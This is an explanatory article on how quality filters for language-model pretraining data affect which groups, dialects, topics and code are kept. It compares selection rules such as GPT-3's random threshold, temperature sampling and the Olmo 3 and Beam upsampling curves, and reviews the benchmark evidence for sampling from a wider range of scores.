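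Regional differences are smaller with sampling than with top-k selection. Across the four criteria, the figures for the regions that Wettig and colleagues list range from 8% to 13% with sampling and from 5% to 24% with top-k selection.

### How the reference set affects who is left out

Lucy and colleagues had already used AboutMe to audit ten older filters. Four were classifiers that differed only in their reference set, so any difference between their results comes from the choice of trusted text. With pages linked from Reddit as the reference set, the top-scored 10% included 43% of game developers' pages and 35% of data scientists'. With Wikipedia as the reference set, sopranos (33%) and composers (31%) were among the groups kept most often. All three classifiers whose reference sets included pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia kept a high share of news sites (27 to 32%).

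The scoring method also affects which documents are left out. One of the other filters used perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. Its average scores for the 50 topics had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier.

Lucy and colleagues also tried removing only the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, but the results were still skewed. A copy of the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. Using a classifier only to remove the worst text, as Nait Saada and colleagues recommend, therefore doesn't avoid the problem, though it keeps most of each group's pages.

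Individuals scored higher than organisations on every filter, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Many of the organisations are businesses selling products, and their pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, with more strings that aren't words. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was weak, and scores had no significant relationship with a country's GDP. Topic generally affected the quality classifiers' scores more than region did.

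The earliest of these audits, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, looked at wealth and education within one country. Besides the tests of length and topic described above, it compares the average scores that a reconstruction of the GPT-3 filter gave to the newspapers of 968 American high schools with census data on the surrounding area. A regression estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant:

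- moving from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one raises the average score by 6.9 percentage points
- a rise of 17 points in the share of adults with a degree raises it by 1 point
- doubling the median home value also raises it by 1 point
- public schools score 1.5 points higher than private ones

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The regression predicts a score gap of about 12 points between the newspapers of two schools, one in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, and the other in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and the median home costs $100,000.

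These factors explain only about 14% of the variation in scores between the schools' newspapers. The schools are not a representative sample, and all of them used the same website template. A difference in average scores also doesn't show how much retention would differ, particularly under GPT-3's filter, which sampled documents according to their scores and had no fixed cut-off.

### Languages and dialects

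Part of the regional skew arises before quality scoring, when the pipeline identifies each page's language. Lucy and colleagues tested four language-identification programs on pages that had already passed a loose check for English. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an Eastern Asian site as one from a Northern European site. Some of the pages mixed languages or repeated the same text in translation. Others were in English, but the software mistook the names of products, people and places for foreign words. Pages from Asia scored lowest on all four programs even after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but a real pipeline applies several in a row, so a group that does poorly on two filters loses pages at both.

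Quality ratings can also depend on language. Wettig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ignore the language of the texts it compared, but the model they trained on its choices still favoured English when rating Wikipedia articles in different languages. Applying one cut-off to all languages would therefore keep too much English. Giving each language its own cut-off would correct the proportions but not any bias in the ranking within a language.

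Dialect needs a separate audit because people seldom name their dialect when they describe themselves online. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines how pretraining data represent African American Language. It evaluates 16 filters, including newer ones such as FineWeb-Edu's classifier and QuRating.

### Subject gaps in current filters

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test on 26 subject categories also showed how FineWeb-Edu's scores vary by subject, with science among the highest. The score distributions differed enough that filtering at the usual threshold of 3, or at a stricter 4, would clearly over-represent some subjects. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that this becomes a fault when a developer's users care about a low-scoring subject, though they don't regard it as a fault in itself.

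Style accounts for some of the gap. After the pages were rewritten to sound like Wikipedia, the 25th-percentile page in "Books and Literature" scored nearly as high as the median page had before.

DCLM's classifier leaves out different text than FineWeb-Edu's. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model, describes FineWeb-Edu as focused on educational material and DCLM as more varied and conversational. This difference showed in the report's test models, each trained on 350 billion tokens. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and ARC, while the one trained on DCLM did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA.

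### The missing code

Code is a useful test case because it is easy to recognise and developers care about it. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* reports that web text filtered with DCLM's classifier contains too little code. It compares several quality filters with leverage score sampling, which chooses as varied a set of pages as possible. Each method kept 40% of a sample of about 30 million web documents, and a simple automatic test counted the code-related documents that remained.

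The method was also tested by training models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, 70% from the selected web pages and 30% from a separate code collection. The models were evaluated on how well they predicted code, measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. As with perplexity, lower is better.

| Selection method | Code documents kept | Estimated retention rate | Bits per byte on code |
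|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage score sampling | 1,879 | 75% | 0.625 |
| DCLM classifier | 1,544 | 62% | 0.637 |
| NemoCurator classifier | 1,378 | 55% | 0.638 |
| Random choice | 1,003 | 40% | 0.645 |
| QuRating | 837 | 33% | 0.640 |
| Dolma 3 classifier | 712 | 28% | 0.656 |

The retention rates are estimates. A random 40% of the pool contained 1,003 code documents, so the whole pool should contain about 2,500.

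DCLM's classifier kept 18% fewer code documents than leverage score sampling, and the model trained on DCLM's selection predicted code slightly worse. The gap in prediction was wider when the models trained only on web pages, at 2.67 bits per byte for DCLM and 2.56 for leverage score sampling. The gap remained with two other selections of added code, so extra code did not fully make up for the difference in the web text.

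But the DCLM classifier kept 54% more code than random choice did, so only QuRating and the Dolma 3 classifier can be criticized for leaving code out. The ratio in the previous section would predict DCLM's result, since code is rare on the web but makes up about 18% of OpenHermes, one of the two sources of DCLM's reference set. The model trained on DCLM's selection also had the best average accuracy on seven language benchmarks, at 51.5%, compared with 49.9% for leverage score sampling and 49.3% for random choice.

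The numbers of code documents probably don't explain the differences in code prediction on their own. Only about one document in 12,000 counted as code in the random selection, and a few hundred more among 12 million seem too few to matter much. QuRating's selection had less code than the random one and still led to slightly better code prediction. The counts may reflect how much other technical writing each method keeps.

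### Measuring the diversity of a whole set

Retention rates cover only the groups that somebody has thought to label. Measures of diversity instead describe how widely a whole set of documents spreads. Two common ones start from embeddings, the text vectors that place similar texts close together. If every vector has length 1, the product x_i · x_j gives the similarity of documents i and j. It is 1 for texts with the same vector and about 0 for unrelated ones. The simplest measure is

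mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − x_i · x_j) over all pairs of documents

The Vendi score looks at the pattern of similarities as well as their average. For n documents, write all the similarities into a table with n rows and n columns, divide every entry by n, and find the table's eigenvalues, λ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how the set's content divides among independent directions. Then

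Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ log λ )

The result can be read as the effective number of different documents. It is 1 if all n documents are identical and n if they have nothing in common.

Topic entropy needs only topic labels. If p is the share of documents on each topic,

topic entropy = −Σ p log p

which is zero when every document is on the same topic and highest when the topics are equally common.

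Two invented sets of four documents show how these measures can disagree. Set A has two copies of a volcano article and two copies of a soup recipe, and the article and the recipe have a similarity of 0. Set B has four different pages about food, and each pair has a similarity of one third.

| | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Topic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
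| Set B | 0.67 | 3.5 | 0 |

In set A, four of the six pairs have a distance of 1 and the two pairs of copies have a distance of 0, so the average distance is 0.67. In set B, every pair has a distance of 0.67, so the average is the same. But the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0 for set A and ½, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅙ for set B, which gives a Vendi score of two effective documents for set A and about three and a half for set B.

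Mean pairwise distance does not detect the duplicates in set A. Topic entropy doesn't either, and it also ignores variety within a topic, so it ranks set A as more diverse. The Vendi score gets this case right, but it depends on what the embeddings capture. If an author's dialect or occupation hardly affects the embedding, losing the authors who share that dialect or occupation will hardly affect the score. None of these metrics measures quality, and a collection of many kinds of spam would score high on all three.

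*Towards Scalable Data Diversification* argues that quality filtering causes a collapse in diversity, but its measurements don't show one for DCLM. The top 40% of pages by DCLM score had a Vendi score of 179, compared with 168 for a random 40% and 204 for leverage score sampling. The DCLM selection also scored higher than the random one on the other six measures tested, although one of those is the logarithm of the Vendi score. This may be because the pool contains many near-identical commercial pages, and removing them leaves a more varied set.

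DCLM normally keeps 10% of documents, and diversity may well fall at that level. Even if it doesn't, a set can become more diverse overall while a small group almost disappears from it, so a high Vendi score for the whole set can't replace an audit.

### Is the missing text worth keeping?

Supporters of strict filtering can reply that much of the removed text is junk. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* criticizes filters but accepts that much of the web is boilerplate, stray code, pornography and hate speech, and that some selection is inevitable. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that the 25 lowest-ranked samples for each of several classifiers were poorly written or uninformative. Lucy and colleagues read 20 random pages from the topics that the filters removed most often, and found lists of product names and specifications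 that would teach a language model little, from sites that had probably relied on pictures.

The argument that discarded pages are mostly spam holds up better for the bottom of the ranking than for the middle. A filter that keeps the top 10% also discards pages that outscore 80% of the pool, and reading the 25 lowest-scored pages doesn't show what those are like. When Wettig and colleagues selected the top 10% for facts and trivia, they removed 99% of manicurists' pages, compared with 51% of ecologists'. Manicurists' pages may well contain fewer facts, but that doesn't make nearly all of them spam.

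A more basic objection is that retention-rate audits use an unbalanced pool as a neutral baseline. Most AboutMe sites with a known location are in the United States or the United Kingdom, and three quarters of all the sites belong to organisations. Internet access also affects who publishes at all. A filter that kept 10% of every group would preserve these imbalances, and one that corrected them would look skewed in an audit. Wettig and colleagues consider it an open question what a fair mix would be. Lucy and colleagues add that some site owners would prefer to be left out, for reasons of copyright or consent.

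A low retention rate is evidence that a filter has changed the mix of documents, but whether the change does harm depends on what the model is for. Wettig and colleagues recommend combining their ratings with manual curation of certain languages and topics. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* goes further and suggests that developers give up the idea of a general-purpose training set.

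## How can a filter draw from the whole range of scores?

To keep some but not all of the text below the cut-off, a developer needs a rule that converts each page's score into a probability of selection or a number of copies. OpenAI published such a rule in 2020, four years before DCLM and FineWeb-Edu appeared. Later rules differ in how fast the probability falls as scores decrease, whether they exclude any pages completely, and how accurate a classifier they require.

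### GPT-3's random threshold

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the report on GPT-3, trained a classifier to tell a reference set of books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit from raw Common Crawl pages. They then drew a random number for each page and kept the page if

random draw > 1 − score

The draws come from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. A page that scores close to 1 passes with almost any draw, while a page that scores close to 0 passes only if the draw is one of the rare large ones.

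Two slightly different distributions go by the name of Pareto, and the difference matters here. The classical one starts at 1, so every draw would be high enough and the filter would keep every page. But the GPT-3 code calls a function from NumPy, a standard software library, whose documentation specifies a shifted version that starts at zero, also called the Lomax distribution. The probability that a Lomax draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^(−α), where α sets how quickly large values become rare. Putting 1 − score in place of x gives

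probability of keeping a page = (2 − score)^(−α)

GPT-3 used α = 9. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open collection of training text, uses the same rule with α = 3. It also lists the share of Common Crawl pages that its own classifier would keep at other values of α.

| α | Odds of keeping a page scored 0.9 | Scored 0.5 | Scored 0.1 | Share of all pages kept with *The Pile*'s classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
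| 1 | 91% | 67% | 53% | 58.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 30% | 15% | 23.9% |
| 9 | 42% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 6.0% |

At GPT-3's setting of α, the filter is about 140 times as likely to keep a page scored 0.9 as a page scored 0.1, but it still keeps about one in 512 pages scored zero. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages, along with some that looked unlike the reference set. They chose α so that the kept pages would have a similar distribution of scores to WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit.

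The same α can keep very different amounts of text. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, puts the share of data that GPT-3's filtering discarded at about 98.7%, which leaves 1.3%. *The Pile*'s classifier would keep 6.0% at the same α of 9. To keep so little, GPT-3's classifier must have given the average page a score below about 0.4. This fits Lucy and colleagues' finding that the regression-based classifiers among their older filters gave most Common Crawl pages low scores. A developer who changes the classifier therefore has to choose α again. *The Pile* simply used the value that produced as much text as was needed.

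The original evidence for the rule is limited. Brown and colleagues report that it lowered loss on several kinds of text outside the training distribution, but Gao points out that they give no detailed analysis. They also report no comparison with an ordinary cut-off, so their result supports filtering in general more than it supports a random threshold.

### Sampling with a temperature

The QuRating method of Wettig and colleagues has a setting, the temperature τ, that controls directly how much the score matters. They rated a collection of 260 billion tokens with the small model that had learned from GPT-3.5's choices between pairs of texts, and then drew pages with

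probability of drawing page i ∝ exp(s_i / τ)

where s_i is the page's rating and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". Only differences between ratings matter in this formula, because adding a constant to every rating multiplies all the odds by the same factor. Stretching the scale does matter, so Wettig and colleagues first rescaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1. At a temperature of 2, a page rated one standard deviation above another is then 1.65 times as likely to be the next one drawn. At a temperature of 1, it is 2.72 times as likely.

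They drew without replacement, so no page could appear twice. Done literally, this would mean drawing one page, removing it, recalculating everyone else's odds and repeating the process many millions of times. A shortcut called the Gumbel top-k trick gives the same result in one pass. For each page, the program picks a random number u between 0 and 1, turns it into noise with the formula g = −log(−log u), and adds the noise to s/τ. It then keeps the pages with the highest totals. Here are three invented pages at a temperature of 2, with room for two of them:

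| Page | Rating s | s/τ | Random number u | Noise g | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.56 | keep |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.50 | keep |
| C | −1.0 | −0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.01 | drop |

Sampling with a temperature is thus the same as adding noise to the ratings and then applying top-k selection. Multiplying the totals by τ doesn't change their order, so the temperature can be read as the amount of noise. At a temperature of 2, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.6, compared with 1 for the ratings. Whether any one page is selected depends much more on chance than on its rating, but across millions of pages the noise averages out and the selection still leans towards high ratings.

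If we assume that the ratings follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how far the sampling shifts toward high ratings. Wettig and colleagues selected 30 billion of their 260 billion tokens, or 11.5%. At that fraction, top-k selection would take everything more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(s/τ) raises its average by 1/τ and leaves its spread unchanged.

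| Selection | Average rating | Spread (standard deviation) | Share rated below the pool's average | KL divergence from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0% | 2.16 |
| Temperature 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16% | 0.50 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 31% | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0 |

These figures are calculated as if a page could be drawn more than once. Each page can be drawn only once, so the highest-rated pages run out early, and the average falls to about 0.87 at a temperature of 1 and to 0.46 at a temperature of 2.

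The last column uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence from earlier to measure how far each selection departs from the pool. A temperature of 2 achieves 30% of top-k's gain in average rating with only 6% of its divergence. No other rule could get a higher average rating for the same divergence, because weights of the form exp(s/τ) maximise

average rating − τ × KL(selection ‖ pool)

Wettig and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to steer chatbots towards answers people prefer, has the same objective, with τ as the penalty for drifting away from the original model. The mathematics shows that the rule raises ratings efficiently, but it can't show whether higher ratings lead to a better model or which temperature to use.

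Wettig and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 on models with 1.3 billion parameters, and a temperature of 2 matched or beat top-k selection on average benchmark accuracy for all four criteria. They selected data separately within each of the collection's sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, so that the ratings could not change each source's share of the data. Rating the full collection took 520 hours on H100 GPUs, and any method that needs a language model's score for every page requires this kind of computation.

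### Drawing evenly from a wider band

A simpler rule lowers the cut-off and picks at random from everything above it. In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this rule to choose data for 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Their "top" datasets contain the 100 billion tokens with the highest scores. Their "sample" datasets contain 100 billion drawn from the top 700 billion, so any text in that band has a one in seven chance of selection and text below it has none.

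The width of the band is the only setting, and its effect depends on the size of the pool. A band seven times the budget is narrow in a pool of many trillions of tokens. In Wettig and colleagues' pool, it would cover 210 of the 260 billion tokens, and the selected text would have an average rating only 0.34 standard deviations above the pool's. Sampling at a temperature of 2 gives a higher average, but it takes about 8% of its text from the lowest-rated 19% of the pool, which the band would exclude. An even draw from a band therefore suits a developer who trusts the score to identify junk but not to rank decent pages.

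There is no formula for the right width of the band. He and colleagues looked for it by training models on bands from 100 to 900 billion tokens wide, which takes a lot of compute.

### Repeating the best pages: Olmo 3

All the rules so far use a page at most once. Quality-aware upsampling varies the number of copies with the score. Suppose a developer needs 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. An ordinary filter would take one copy of the best 25%. The developer could instead take three copies of the best 5% and one copy of the next 10%, which also adds up to 250 billion tokens.

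In this example, the upsampled dataset covers a narrower range of scores than the filtered one and has fewer distinct tokens (150 billion versus 250 billion). Upsampling widens the range only when compared with a stricter filter that would have to repeat all of its pages to fill the budget.

Ettinger and colleagues used upsampling for the web text in Olmo 3. They first removed duplicates more thoroughly than most pipelines do, so that any repetition in the final dataset would be deliberate. They sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages within each topic with a fastText classifier. The classifier's reference set adds chatbot conversations to DCLM's two sources. They then split each topic into 20 buckets, each covering five percentiles of quality, for 480 buckets in all.

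The topics' shares of the training data come from a separate procedure. The team trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict how well a mixture would do on each test, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. This gives each topic a target number of tokens, and an upsampling curve then spreads the target over the topic's quality range:

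f(x) = 0 if x < a

f(x) = C × (x − a)^p × exp(λ(x − a)) if x ≥ a

Here x is a page's position in its topic's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and f(x) is the number of copies. The team set a to 0.40, which drops the bottom 40% of every topic. They then searched numerically for values of C, p and λ that satisfy three conditions:

- the average of f over the whole range equals the target number of tokens divided by the number the topic holds
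- the top bucket is repeated no more than 7 times on average, a limit the team found by experiment
- λ is not negative, so the curve keeps rising

Many curves can satisfy these conditions, and the search doesn't look for the one that would train the best model. As an example, take a topic whose target equals the number of tokens it holds, so that the average of f has to be 1. The values p = 2, λ = 0 and C = 13.9 work, and they give these rates:

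| Percentile range | Average copies |
|---|---|
| 0–40 | 0 |
| 40–45 | 0.01 |
| 55–60 | 0.43 |
| 65–70 | 1.05 |
| 80–85 | 2.51 |
| 90–95 | 3.83 |
| 95–100 | 4.59 |

A rate of 0.43 means 43% of the bucket goes into the training data. If the target were 1.6 times as large, a curve of the same shape would repeat the top bucket 7.35 times, which exceeds the limit. Meeting the limit would require a flatter curve, such as one with p = 1, which repeats the top bucket 5.1 times.

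To test the method, the team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The experiment simulates a full run that needs 4.51 trillion tokens from a web pool of about 8 trillion. If a filter keeps only 10% of that pool, the full run has to use every page 5.6 times. The team measured performance on question answering, mathematics and code in bits per byte, where lower is better.

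| Training data | Copies of each page | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Upsampling curve | varies | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The curve beats every cut-off on all three tests. On mathematics and code, its lead over the best cut-off is much larger than the differences between the cut-offs, while on question answering the lead and the differences are about the same size. These results are better evidence for unequal weights than for a wide range of scores, because the curve draws on the top 60% of pages, which is not much more than the top 50%, and moving the cut-off from 5% to 50% has no consistent effect.

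The comparison may also be uneven. Ettinger and colleagues matched the repetition in the filtered datasets to that of the full run, but they built the upsampled dataset directly to a target of 100 billion tokens. If the upsampled dataset contained less repetition as a result, that would explain some of its lead.

A further experiment tested upsampling and the choice of topic mixture, separately and together. Choosing the topic mixture alone gave 1.005 on question answering, 0.778 on mathematics and 0.872 on code, where lower figures are better. Upsampling alone did worse on question answering (1.022) and mathematics (0.821) but better on code (0.809). Using both gave the best results on all three (0.993, 0.758 and 0.783). A simpler curve without the power term p came close (1.002, 0.782 and 0.787), so the exact shape seems to matter less than having a curve at all. None of these datasets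 did as well on mathematics or code as the upsampled one in the comparison with cut-offs, which suggests that the two experiments differed in more than the choice of pages. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain.

### Beam's quality tiers

*Beam Model Technical Report* adopts the Olmo 3 approach and tests its parts separately. Beam, a model from the company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. Its developers divided their English web text into twenty quality tiers with equal numbers of tokens. They then tested how many tiers to keep and how to weight the ones they kept.

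They measured the answers in compute efficiency. They trained baseline models of several sizes and fitted a curve relating the loss L on held-out text to the amount of training computation C:

L = a × C^b + c

Here a, b and c are fitted constants, and c is the loss that remains however much computation is used. The curve gives the computation the baseline recipe would need to reach any given loss. A new recipe's compute efficiency is this amount, at the loss the new recipe reached, divided by the computation the new recipe used. A value of 1.10 means the baseline would need 10% more computation to reach the same loss. The developers treat changes under 5% as noise.

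Small experiments are misleading when the final run repeats data, because a small model trains on so few tokens that it would never see the same page twice. The developers therefore shrank the available data in proportion to each test run, which kept the number of passes over each source about the same as in the final run. Their test models ranged from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, but the developers found little signal in models below 500 million.

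To decide how many tiers to keep, they trained models on the top N tiers, again drawing evenly from the band, and repeated the text more as N fell so that the total amount of training text stayed the same. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers, or 15% of the text, and the largest with the top six, or 30%. If this trend is real, filters chosen from experiments on small models will tend to be too strict for large ones.

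The final run was much larger than any of these tests, so the developers kept nine tiers, or 45% of the text. This reduced the English web text from 14.9 to 6.7 trillion tokens. The choice extrapolates the trend, since fewer than nine tiers worked best in every test.

The developers kept the nine tiers fixed, compared several weighting curves, and chose one that repeats the best text about twice and averages about 1.5 copies. It was about 10% more compute-efficient than weighting the tiers equally. This comparison isolates the effect of the weights better than the Olmo 3 test because both datasets come from the same pages. But the gain is only about twice the noise threshold, and the curve is far flatter than Olmo 3's, where the best pages can appear seven times.

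The choice of classifier had a larger effect. When the developers kept the same curve but changed the classifier that sorted pages into tiers, their own was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's on general web text. Both results concern how well a model predicts held-out text chosen by the developers, so they may not carry over to benchmarks.

### What each rule assumes about the score

A classifier's mistakes do different amounts of damage under different rules.

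| Rule | What it uses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k selection, or an even draw from a band | Which side of the cut-off a page is on | Misplaced pages near the cut-off |
| GPT-3's random threshold | The score as an absolute number | A classifier whose scores run high or low overall |
| Temperature sampling | The gaps between ratings | A scale that is stretched in some parts and squeezed in others |
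| Upsampling curve | The page's rank | Wrong order anywhere above the lowest tiers |

Suppose a classifier ranks pages perfectly but gives scores that are all too close to zero. Top-k selection and upsampling would still choose the same pages, because the order hasn't changed. GPT-3's rule would keep far fewer pages, and temperature sampling would become almost uniform unless the developer rescaled the scores.

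Ranks have a weakness too, because they don't measure absolute quality. Olmo 3's curves drop the bottom 40% of every topic, whether the topic is full of spam or almost all decent writing.

Upsampling also requires a classifier to rank pages sensibly across most of the range. With the example curve above, a classifier that confused pages at the 50th and 70th percentiles would swap pages that should hardly appear with pages that should appear more than once. Beam's developers therefore tested existing classifiers before building their own. In two of the tests, they measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good page scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. In the other, they measured the rank correlation with the reference ranking of about 100 documents described earlier.

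| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Beam's main classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages labelled by a language model (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Difficult pages picked by hand (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Reference ranking (correlation) | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

DCLM's order was almost unrelated to the reference ranking. This is consistent with its success as a filter, because its developers designed it to find the top 10%. Beam's classifier had an advantage in the first test because the same language model judge labelled both the test data and the classifier's training data. The compute-efficiency result is more convincing because it depends on trained models rather than on labels.

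The developers improved the classifier's ranking partly by changing its training examples. They kept a base of ordinary web pages and added more pages in rare formats and more pages that an older classifier had scored in the middle or upper part of its range.

Even a reliable order is useful only if higher-scoring pages are better for training. This may not always hold, since middle score bands often trained better predictors than the top one in data-conditioning tests by Nait Saada and colleagues. None of the rules here could favor a middle-scoring page over a top-scoring one, because under all of them a higher score never lowers a page's odds or its number of copies.

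The rules therefore weaken a score's bias toward certain kinds of pages but don't remove it. In the AboutMe audit, sampling at a temperature of 2 favoured the same kinds of pages as top-k selection, but less strongly. Gao found a similar effect with GPT-3's rule, using a classifier whose reference set was pages linked from Reddit. As he raised α, the share of book-like pages in the selection stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, and then fell sharply. He also trained 1.3-billion-parameter models, each on a 40-gigabyte selection. As the filter became stricter, their average accuracy rose at first and then fell.

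Ranking pages within topics, as Olmo 3 does, stops the classifier from favouring one topic over another, but it doesn't help text in a dialect or style that scores low within every topic.

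## Do models learn more from a wider range of scores?

In most direct comparisons so far, models trained on a sample from a wide range of scores did at least as well on average as models trained only on the top-scored text. These comparisons are few and use models of 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters. The size of the benefit depends on which score and which test are used, and one group found that using only the top-scored text worked better.

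### Equal averages, different strengths

Wettig and colleagues made the comparison for their four scores in 2024. They trained each 1.3-billion-parameter model for one epoch on 30 billion tokens selected from their collection, then tested it on ten tasks, with a few solved examples in the prompt. Five tasks test reading comprehension (including the ARC science questions), three test everyday reasoning, and two test world knowledge. The researchers also measured each model's perplexity on 50 million tokens held out from the same collection.

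| Selection | Perplexity | Reading comprehension (%) | Everyday reasoning (%) | World knowledge (%) | Average of ten tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | 8.96 | 50.9 | 55.0 | 14.9 | 44.9 |
| Educational value, top-k | 10.59 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 14.4 | 46.7 |
| Educational value, temperature 2 | 8.91 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 15.7 | 46.7 |
| Facts and trivia, top-k | 10.56 | 54.3 | 51.7 | 15.5 | 45.8 |
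| Facts and trivia, temperature 2 | 8.91 | 52.7 | 55.6 | 15.6 | 46.2 |
| Writing style, top-k | 10.53 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 13.5 | 43.4 |
| Writing style, temperature 2 | 8.90 | 51.0 | 55.8 | 14.1 | 45.0 |
| Required expertise, top-k | 11.54 | 52.8 | 48.7 | 14.3 | 43.9 |
| Required expertise, temperature 2 | 8.93 | 52.7 | 55.5 | 15.0 | 46.0 |

The difference is clearest in perplexity. Top-k selection by educational value gave a perplexity 18% higher than uniform choice did. Sampling gave a lower perplexity than uniform choice under all four criteria, although by less than 1%. Uniform choice should have an advantage on this test, because its training data have the same mix of text as the held-out data.

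Accuracy did not show the same large gap as perplexity, and Wettig and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two across their models. For educational value, top-k selection and sampling had the same average accuracy, 46.7%. For the other three criteria, top-k selection averaged lower than sampling, by 0.4 points for facts, 1.6 for writing style and 2.1 for expertise. In the Arabic experiments by AlOtaibi's group, repeated runs of a model of about this size had a standard deviation of 0.35 points. By that rough measure, the difference for facts could be chance, but the differences for writing style and expertise probably aren't.

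The tie for educational value also depends on the choice of tasks. Top-k selection did better than sampling on reading comprehension, which makes up half of the average, and worse on everyday reasoning and world knowledge. If the three groups of tasks counted equally, sampling would lead by 0.4 points. The top-k model for expertise had the most uneven results, beating uniform choice by 1.9 points on reading comprehension but trailing it by 6.3 points on everyday reasoning.

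Sampling gave more consistent results across tasks than top-k selection. The model trained on text sampled by educational value beat the model trained on uniformly sampled text on all ten tasks, while every top-k model did worse than the uniform model on at least one. Its average score also nearly matched the 46.8% of a model trained on 50% more text, chosen at random.

As a control, Wettig and colleagues reversed the ratings and selected the lowest-rated text. None of these selections raised the overall average by much, but text rated low for facts or for expertise improved results on all three everyday reasoning tasks. For those tasks, the two scores apparently rank text in nearly reverse order. So a wider range of scores may help partly because it includes text that the score rates too low, whether or not the resulting dataset is more diverse.

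### Widening the band in steps

He and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on Nemotron-CC text drawn from score bands of different widths. The narrowest band gave the worst results. It held only the 100 billion tokens needed for training, so using it amounted to top-k selection.

They also compared their "top" datasets with their "sample" datasets, which they drew from a band seven times as wide, for particular scores, including perplexity and a combined score. They built the combined score from eleven ratings that a GPT model gave to a sample of documents for qualities such as coherence, depth of knowledge and difficulty. They used principal component analysis, which turns correlated ratings into fewer, uncorrelated components, and averaged the first four.

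| Selection | ARC-Challenge (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | HellaSwag (%) | SciQ (%) | PIQA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the whole pool | 35.0 | 62.7 | 58.3 | 85.5 | 74.5 | 63.2 |
| Perplexity, top | 37.9 | 62.8 | 54.7 | 83.4 | 74.7 | 62.7 |
| Perplexity, sampled | 36.1 | 64.3 | 58.4 | 85.8 | 74.8 | 63.9 |
| Combined score, top | 35.3 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 58.6 |
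| Combined score, sampled | 39.2 | 64.8 | 58.9 | 80.6 | 75.1 | 63.7 |
| First component only, top | 36.4 | 60.4 | 43.1 | 81.1 | 64.4 | 57.1 |

Two ARC-Easy scores appear to be swapped in the published results, so the figures here use the corrected values. The paper lists 64.8% for the top selection by combined score and 57.9% for the sampled selection. Swapping these values makes both rows match their printed averages, which neither does as published, so the mistake is almost certainly in the ARC-Easy column. If the averages were wrong instead, sampling would still be ahead, but by 2.4 points rather than 5.1.

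The paper also labels the column for SciQ, a set of science questions, as "SIQA", the name of a social reasoning test, so He and colleagues seem to have tested social reasoning. The scores in this column reach 87%, but models of this size do much worse on SIQA. The 1.1-billion-parameter models in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* scored between 44% and 46% on it. The column's scores also have one fewer decimal place than the others, which fits SciQ's test set of 1,000 questions.

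With perplexity as the quality score, sampling across the score range beat selecting only the top-ranked documents by 1.2 points and random selection by 0.7. More than half of the gain over top-ranked selection came from HellaSwag, and top-ranked selection did better on ARC-Challenge.

These gaps are not large compared with the noise. He and colleagues report results for what appears to be the same version of their selection method in two places, and the averages, recalculated from the individual tests, differ by 0.7 points. The advantage over random choice is no larger than that. The 5.1-point gap for the combined score is much too big for this noise to explain.

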